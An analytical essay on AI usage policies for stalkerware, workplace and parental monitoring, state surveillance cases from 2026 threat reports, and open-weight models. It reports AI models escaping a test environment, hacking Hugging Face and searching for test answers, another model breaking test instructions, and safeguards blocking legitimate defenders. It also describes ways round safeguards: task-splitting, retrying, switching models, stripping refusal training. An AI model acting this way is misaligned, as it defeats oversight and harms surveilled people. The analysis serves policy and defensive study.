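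The malware clause doesn't reliably solve the problem. Anthropic's classifiers treat stalkerware as malware, but people usually define malware as software that acts against the owner's wishes, and in this case the owner wants it. The wife might argue, perhaps rightly, that the phone was a gift and therefore hers, but a coding agent can't settle that dispute.

The question doesn't arise under the person clause. His wife hasn't agreed to the monitoring, so he may not track her. Anthropic can object before he installs anything, because another clause covers building surveillance tools. The exemption for a user's own systems doesn't help him, because it applies only to the computer section.

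The device clause is still useful because the person being monitored may not own the device. If the wife agreed to share her location through a phone her employer owned, her consent would satisfy the person clause, but the couple would still need the employer's permission to install the app, since a user has to satisfy both clauses.

Consent can also mean very little. An abusive partner can demand it, and a person who agreed to share their location during a relationship may forget to turn sharing off when it ends. Anthropic's policy doesn't say what makes consent valid or how long it lasts. When a user says of his wife "she's fine with it", an agent has only his word, as it does when a user says "I own this website", but a wife's consent is much less likely than website ownership to be supported by a contract or public record.

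Some abuse needs no monitoring software. An agent that can operate a browser on a shared family computer could use a saved password to open a partner's email. Anthropic's guidance on agents separately bans using another person's stored login details to access their account without authorization, so the ban applies no matter who owns the computer.

### The employer's laptop

A company that owns a laptop can authorize monitoring software on it, but it also needs the employee's consent if the software tracks the employee. Recording which websites the employee visits counts as tracking, while checking that the laptop has the latest security updates hardly does.

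Many employers give notice of monitoring instead of asking for consent, by putting a paragraph in the staff handbook and telling new employees to read it. Anthropic's guidance on agents, as it stood in April 2026, bans tracking people "without notification or consent", so a notice might be enough. But the main policy mentions only consent, and its exemption for tracking that people have agreed to gives no workplace example, so a cautious employer would get signed consent.

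Signed consent may also carry little legal weight in Europe, where data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely agree to monitoring by an employer who could fire them. Companies therefore usually have to rely on another legal basis, such as a legitimate business interest. This means an employer could monitor its staff lawfully and openly and still lack the consent that Anthropic requires. Anthropic probably doesn't mean to forbid all such monitoring, but the text gives the employer no clear exemption.

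Anthropic has extra rules for employers who use Claude's output to judge their workers. If Claude recommends disciplining someone because of what monitoring software recorded, a qualified person must review the recommendation, and the company must tell the employee that it used AI. Anthropic also prohibits software that infers employees' emotions, for instance from their webcams, except for medical or safety reasons.

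### The young child's tablet

The policy's wording is weakest on parental controls. Anthropic's surveillance section has no exception for parents, even though a six-year-old can't meaningfully consent to having a tablet's location tracked. Read literally, the person clause would forbid a mother from asking Claude Code for a program that shows her which websites her child has visited.

Anthropic almost certainly doesn't intend this. The sensible reading is that a parent can consent for a young child, as parents do for medical treatment. But that reading is harder to apply to older children. A 16-year-old who bought a phone with their own wages has a reasonable claim to some privacy, and a hidden program that copies all their messages does much the same thing as the one the husband wanted. The Retina-X settlement named parents and employers, and Anthropic could do the same in a sentence or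 two.

Neither of Anthropic's two clauses mentions hiding the software, although that is the sign of stalkerware a coding agent is most likely to notice. When a request is doubtful, an agent could build the app with a permanent icon and a notice on the monitored phone. This would make little difference to a parent or an employer but would remove most of the app's appeal to a stalker. It would not protect someone whose partner monitors them openly and threatens them if they object, and a user who can program might remove the notice.

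### OpenAI's privacy clause

OpenAI's usage policy forbids attempts to compromise the privacy of others, including attempts to "monitor, profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization". The authorization must come from the person whose information it is, so the husband in the earlier example would break this rule even if he owned the phone. Anthropic needs a second clause to cover that case.

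Anthropic's clause on building surveillance tools directly covers someone who writes stalkerware to sell. OpenAI's wording arguably covers them too, but a reviewer has to interpret writing the software as an attempt to compromise other people's privacy.

For employers, OpenAI's clause is narrower than Anthropic's because it covers only private or sensitive information. That surely includes the contents of an employee's personal email, but it might not include a log of which programs run on a work laptop. Like Anthropic, OpenAI bans inferring people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons, and it extends the ban to schools.

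Parents have the same difficulty under both policies. OpenAI's long section on protecting children and teenagers from harmful content and exploitation doesn't mention parents who want to monitor their own children.

### Surveillance cases from 2026

The surveillance cases Anthropic has published involve governments and their contractors far more often than people spying on their partners. Its September threat report describes operations it disrupted between January and July 2026. The users were linked to Iran, China, Mali and one commercial surveillance vendor.

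Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units, which it links with high confidence to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One unit claimed to have surveilled and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though Anthropic doesn't say that it confirmed this number. The same unit used Claude to analyze 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

A different unit, based in Qom, built a malicious Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility. A member of the unit used it to collect the identities of social media users in bulk. The unit also had Claude help with tools for linking phone numbers and messaging accounts to real people.

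Both units fed data into a central case-management system called Arman. Each person's file included their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, along with a tab labeled "action". Claude refused explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards "did not refuse many of the surveillance software tooling requests".

This failure is partly understandable, because building a web page to display database records is among the most ordinary programming tasks. But the unit that built a front end for Arman gave Claude the system's source code. That code presumably referred to the contents of the files. If so, the project contained better evidence of its purpose than most stalkerware would.

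The device clause hardly applies to Arman, because the system's owner wanted the new front end and analyzing tweets doesn't involve monitoring anyone's device. The person clause fits much better because it expressly covers tracking people "through analysis of previously collected data". Anthropic said its 2026 policy revision drew on the surveillance misuse it had seen over the past year.

The project in the report that affected the most people was in Mali. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude for most of the engineering on Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform could recognize a speaker's voice across different SIM cards and flag people who used encryption. The consultant designed it to get around a Malian requirement that certain records be disclosed only with a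 court order.

A state can often compel phone companies to cooperate. The network owners have then authorized the monitoring in some sense, but the subscribers have not consented. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped further engineering help but did not affect the finished platform, because it runs on the intelligence service's own computers with a local AI model.

Several Chinese cases involved more analysis of people than new software. One user had Claude sort messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups to find people in Syria who might inform on Uyghur fighters, and looked for targets with financial troubles or relatives still in Xinjiang. In another case, Claude refused to process a weekly report on suppressing dissent, but the user tried again and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for "control". Anthropic also found a case in which Claude complied over many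 sessions without any intervention.

The commercial vendor's product was still in its pilot stage. It sent Claude batches of about 25 social media posts to estimate where each author lived, which demographic group they belonged to and whether they supported the government. Anthropic says the account was used by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which public research suggests is an Israeli-Singaporean company.

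Another Iranian case is closer to stalkerware, because the user built tools with many of the functions a jealous partner would want. They recorded keystrokes, took screenshots and copied contacts, messages and media from Android phones. The user spread the work across 16 single-user organizations on free accounts. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less consistent when the user split the project into small tasks that each looked like normal web development.

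The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without changing whom governments target. The cases in the report fit this, since they mainly involved dissidents, minorities and exiles whom these governments had long watched. The change is still serious for those people. Anthropic says that one Chinese religious affairs unit, which once had many teams of analysts, had shrunk to a single office that used an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

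The report's lack of domestic stalkerware doesn't show that people seldom ask for it. Anthropic selects its most notable and novel cases, and one man's request for an app to read his wife's messages is neither. Such a request is also harder to find through account monitoring, because a simple app might take one evening to build and look like a parental control throughout, while a state program leaves weeks of activity for investigators to piece together.

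### Refusal tests for surveillance

Anthropic's 122-prompt Claude Code test includes monitoring software but has no separate score for it. The computer-use test in the company's September 1 system card seems more promising, because one of its three areas is surveillance and unauthorized data collection.

But its scores also cover harmful content and scaled abuse, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 112 tasks belong to each area. If 37 of them concerned surveillance, Mythos 5.1 could have refused anywhere from 57% to 100% of those, depending on how many of its 16 failures were among them.

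The test may not cover stalkerware. Its three areas closely match three of the four headings in Anthropic's guidance on agents. The surveillance heading lists tracking people's online activities, compiling profiles of them and using facial recognition. Installing monitoring software without authorization comes under the fourth heading, unauthorized system access, which isn't one of the test's areas. The tasks could still include an example or two, but a good score is mainly evidence that a model declines to collect information about strangers online.

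Opus 5.5's weaker results on tracking and surveillance came from long conversations. Such conversations are a realistic test, because a user can begin by asking how to find a lost phone and only later mention that somebody else is carrying it. But the tests can't show whether a coding agent would reconsider an app it had half built.

There seems to be little or no published research on how AI models handle stalkerware. A useful test could present a model with the same program several times, changing only who owns the phone, who carries it, and whether that person knows about the monitoring. A model would do badly if it had learned to look for the word "spy" or if it accepted proof of purchase as permission.

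Such a test should also include requests from victims. Someone who suspects that a former partner has put stalkerware on their phone may ask an agent to look for it and explain what it has been sending. The alarming words in the request could lead the agent to refuse, which could leave the person under surveillance. Anthropic's surveillance section exempts authorized security research, but it doesn't mention people trying to find out whether someone is watching them.

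### Separate terms for governments

Courts and legislatures judge secret police monitoring by whether the police have legal authority, usually a warrant, because asking the suspect for consent would end the investigation. Section 2512 likewise exempts American government agencies and their contractors when they make interception devices in the normal course of their work.

Anthropic's standard policy has no such exemption. The person clause expressly bans using the company's products for predictive policing or for monitoring in law enforcement investigations, so a detective with a valid warrant couldn't use an ordinary Claude account to track a suspect. Police and courts may still use Claude for legal research and analysis.

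However, Anthropic's policy allows the company to sign contracts with certain government customers that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities". Anthropic must first judge that the contract's restrictions and safeguards are adequate to mitigate the potential harms. The clause doesn't list which governments qualify or which restrictions Anthropic may change, and it doesn't rule out surveillance.

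OpenAI requires its review and approval before anyone uses its services for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes. The October 2025 policy already required this for national security and intelligence, and the version that took effect on November 20, 2026, added law enforcement. Each approval applies only to a specific partner and use, and may involve written terms. OpenAI says that approved customers must still follow its principles on mass domestic surveillance and on evading legal oversight, so a contract is not supposed to remove these public limits.

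Under either policy, people a government watches depend on the AI developer's judgment of that government and on whether its officials respect the legal limits. Software can make those limits easier to ignore. In Mali, the consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part of Lakana 360 that writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, so an officer could request one without showing court approval.

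## Open-weight models and third-party coding tools, 2023 to 2026

Mali's Lakana 360 platform uses an AI model that runs on the intelligence service's own computers. Most models that can run this way are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their files and use them outside the developer's control. A free harness such as OpenCode can turn such a model into a coding agent.

Once people can download a model, only two of the five layers of defense remain, and both are weaker. The usage policy becomes a license that comes with the files, and the model keeps whatever refusal training it had. The other three layers, classifiers, account monitoring and verified access, depend on the developer running the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, warns that a release permanently removes these measures, because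 people can copy and share the files. It adds that anyone with the files can often undo the refusal training easily.

### Licenses that forbid malware

Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* forbids creating malware or anything else that could "disable, overburden, interfere with or impair" a website or computer system. This covers denial-of-service tools and, read literally, load testing, since a serious load test is meant to overburden a site. The policy has no exemption for owners testing their own sites or for malware researchers. In its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, Meta tells researchers and government agencies whose work the policy prohibits to email the company a detailed request.

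Meta's Llama policy bans collecting private information "without rights and consents required by applicable laws". A European employer who lawfully monitors staff without their consent would therefore comply with it, though perhaps not with Anthropic's policy.

Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which covered its earlier open-weight models, incorporate a separate list of banned uses, the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Like Google's general policy, it lists malware alongside scams and phishing. Google reserves the right to update the list, so the rules can change after somebody has downloaded the model.

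The license DeepSeek (2023) wrote for its early models forbids any use that breaks the law or infringes other people's rights, but it doesn't mention malware. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same limits on the next user. DeepSeek also claims the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but it has no obvious way to switch off a copy on a computer it can't reach.

The MIT and Apache licenses, which programmers have used for ordinary software for decades, don't restrict what people use the licensed material for. The MIT text, as it appears in Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), lets people use the software "without restriction" if they meet a few conditions, such as keeping the copyright notice. Someone who writes ransomware with an MIT-licensed model may be committing a crime but isn't breaking the license.

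### What the models of late 2026 allow

All three companies have since released models under these simpler terms. *DeepSeek-R1*, by contributors to an open-source forum, notes that DeepSeek switched to the MIT license with its R1 model. Google moved to the Apache license with Gemma 4, praising the license's "well-understood terms" (*Gemma 4*, 2026). Meta also chose Apache for Muse Glimmer, a small coding model released in August 2026.

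Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists the licenses of many current models, including most of these:

| Model | Developer | License |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | MIT |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro | Xiaomi | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Its own |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Its own |
| Qwen3.8 27B | Alibaba | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Glimmer | Meta | Apache 2.0 |

According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the model's license follows the MIT text almost word for word and adds a condition. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes the main change in Moonshot's license. A company that sells access to models and has revenue above $20 million over 12 months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses Kimi K3 commercially.

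Dropping the ban on malware from a model's license probably makes little difference to criminals. To enforce the ban, a developer would have to discover the misuse, identify the person responsible and sue. Someone willing to risk prison for extortion is also unlikely to worry about breaching a license. A ban is more useful against a business that hosts the model or distributes a version tuned for crime, because the developer can find the business and it has something to lose.

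Developers have published little about whether they have ever enforced these clauses against malware authors. Meta's policy lists an email address for reporting violations but doesn't explain what the company does with the reports. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) found that only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

### Coding tools built on other companies' models

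Many programmers use a model through another company's product. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, and GitHub Copilot offers a similar choice. Users must follow both the tool's terms and the model developer's, and the model developer's safeguards still apply.

Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* explains that when Claude blocks a request in Cursor, the block comes from Anthropic. A reply to a user's complaint on Cursor's forum, in a thread titled *Request blocked by Anthropic*, said that Cursor only passes the request along and can't change the decision. The reply added that the filter checks the whole conversation and codebase, so a harmless message can trigger it, and suggested switching to a different model.

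That is good advice for an honest programmer, but a dishonest one can follow it too. A June 2026 copy of Cursor's documentation on Tech Dev Notes has pages for the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 as well as for Claude and GPT. Anthropic sees only the requests sent to Claude, so Cursor is better placed to notice when someone takes a refused request to another model. Only Cursor can close that person's Cursor account.

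A model developer may not know which of a tool's users sent a suspicious request. In its documentation for businesses that build on its models, OpenAI warns that it may temporarily cut off a customer whose suspicious cybersecurity traffic passes certain thresholds. If that customer runs a coding tool, one attacker could cause thousands of programmers to lose access. To avoid this, the customer can send a separate identifier for each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person. The identifier links each user's requests but needn't reveal the user's name.

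Security professionals who use these tools still need the model developer's approval for looser safeguards. In Cursor, an administrator applies for a chosen group of employees, Anthropic decides, and Cursor checks for the decision every two hours. Cursor can't then apply its Privacy Mode or promise zero data retention for the group's requests to the approved Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, the first two levels of access are available through outside tools that support the program, but Specialized Access is not.

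Open-weight models can also run inside a hosted tool. Amazon's coding tool Kiro runs Chinese models on servers in Virginia, according to Kiro's *DeepSeek, MiniMax, and Qwen now available as open weight model options*. Amazon can add filters or close an account, even though the models' developers can't. Google also offers its Gemma models through its own servers. In *GEMMA API. Important question*, Dawid_M asked which rules applied to a homemade coding tool. The answer was that Google's service terms and prohibited use policy applied, because the tool reached Gemma through Google's servers. They would not have applied in the same way to a downloaded copy.

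### How often open-weight models refuse

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has some of the best public evidence on refusals. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most of CAISI's 30 requests for help with attacks, each of which had a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose. Publicly known jailbreaks made little difference and often produced less detailed answers.

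CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten browser-exploit tasks from ExploitBench. None of the tasks mentioned a victim or a crime, and the model never refused. It seems to refuse mainly when a user states bad intent, which an attacker has no reason to do. Hosted models also struggle with harmful requests that sound innocent, but they usually have a classifier as a second check.

Other open-weight models did no better on similar work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks on a simulated company network. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks in UK AISI's tests, but the refusals barely slowed the testers and were mostly in reverse engineering, which mainly helps defenders.

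Z.ai took more precautions with GLM-5.3. It had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and in August 2026 it announced that it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.ai added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. The article also quotes a researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI who believed that no Chinese lab had previously publicly delayed releasing weights for safety reasons.

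The screening and monitoring protect only copies that Z.ai or another careful company runs. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control what people did with the model after the release. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. Their comparison reflects the choice an attacker faces between GLM-5.3 and Claude, but it doesn't show whether Claude's refusal training or its other safeguards made the difference.

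Even these results overstate how well open-weight models resist misuse, because the testers left in place the models' refusal training, which users can remove. CAISI describes its figures as a lower bound on how easy misuse is. Its 30 requests covered exploits, sabotage and evading defenses, but its description of them doesn't mention stalkerware, so the refusal rate for covert monitoring software is even less certain than for hosted models.

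### Will attackers switch?

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". If criminals can download a capable model, strict rules on hosted ones mainly burden the people who obey them, so Uren argues that governments should spend less effort on guardrails and more on securing computer systems. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) similarly argues that attackers who control their own models can break the usual protections, so defenders need AI with offensive skills.

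UK AISI found in July that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Kimi K3, released in July, beat GLM-5.2 but was still well short of the strongest models. It did not gain full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average.

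GLM-5.3 narrowed the gap further a month later. Z.ai's own report, *GLM-5.3*, gives the model a score of 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.6%. It was much weaker at exploiting them, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against Sol's 76.5%. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found the model could carry out multistage attacks but also broke test instructions, which is a reason for some caution about its benchmark scores. Fasano and colleagues nonetheless compare its ability to build exploits with that of Mythos Preview, which was only about four months older.

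A lead of a few months helps if defenders use it to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same capability. It matters much less for a basic password stealer, a flooding tool or an app that copies a partner's messages, because none of these requires a leading model. For these programs, Uren is right that attackers who are willing to switch models can already do so.

So far, many attackers have kept using hosted models instead of switching to open-weight ones. Uren describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, although free alternatives were available. Cisco's prompt logs from attackers' computers also came from tools that normally use hosted models. The logs are especially useful here because criminals who run downloaded models never appear in AI developers' threat reports.

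Some attackers have switched to open-source models. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first 'near-autonomous' AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that hackers used them to attack the Taiwanese government. The Israeli security firm Dream recovered 1,395 files from the operation, in which separate agents handled different targets and techniques. The evidence pointed to a Chinese-speaking operator, but Dream didn't link the attack to a state or a named group, according to SecurityBrief Asia.

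Others stay with hosted models, which are usually more capable and come with a polished coding agent, even though open-weight models can cost less. UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. However, a criminal using stolen API keys pays nothing for a hosted model.

The hacker in Uren's account also had little reason to leave the hosted models. In more than 1,000 sessions, the two models flagged only ten violations between them. Criminals' continued use of hosted models therefore partly reflects how weak the rules on those models were. The much stricter classifiers of mid-2026 give attackers a stronger reason to switch. It is too early to tell how many will.

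Rules on hosted models still have some use when open-weight models are available. Someone who switches to an open-weight model usually has to accept a less capable one, and may need to rent computers and set up an agent. These are small obstacles for an organized group, but they might stop an impulsive person with no technical skills. The objection to these rules is strongest where a block greatly hinders defenders and a downloadable model offers the same help.

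### Open models in defensive work

Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, ran into such a block in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems over a weekend and stole login credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the security team first sent a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack to leading hosted models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the hosted models as Claude Opus and Fable.

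The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. No stolen credentials or attack data left the company during the analysis. Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need one. Verified access that takes two days to obtain is of little use to a team that applies after an intruder has broken in.

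The attack came from two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). OpenAI had been testing them when they escaped their test environment and searched for the answers to the test. The incident therefore isn't evidence about which models criminals choose, but an attack by a criminal would have left much the same log.

Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, drew the broader lesson that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face depends on open models, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The company's incident report is more restrained, stating that the episode is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. *When guardrails go wrong*, which criticizes the block, also accepts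 that models should refuse clearly criminal requests.

Open-weight models also help defenders who are poorly served by the verified access programs. An independent researcher can use one to write a demonstration exploit without belonging to an approved organization, and a penetration tester can keep details of a hospital's security weaknesses off an AI company's servers. Nobody can withdraw a downloaded model in the middle of a job, the way Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 in June.
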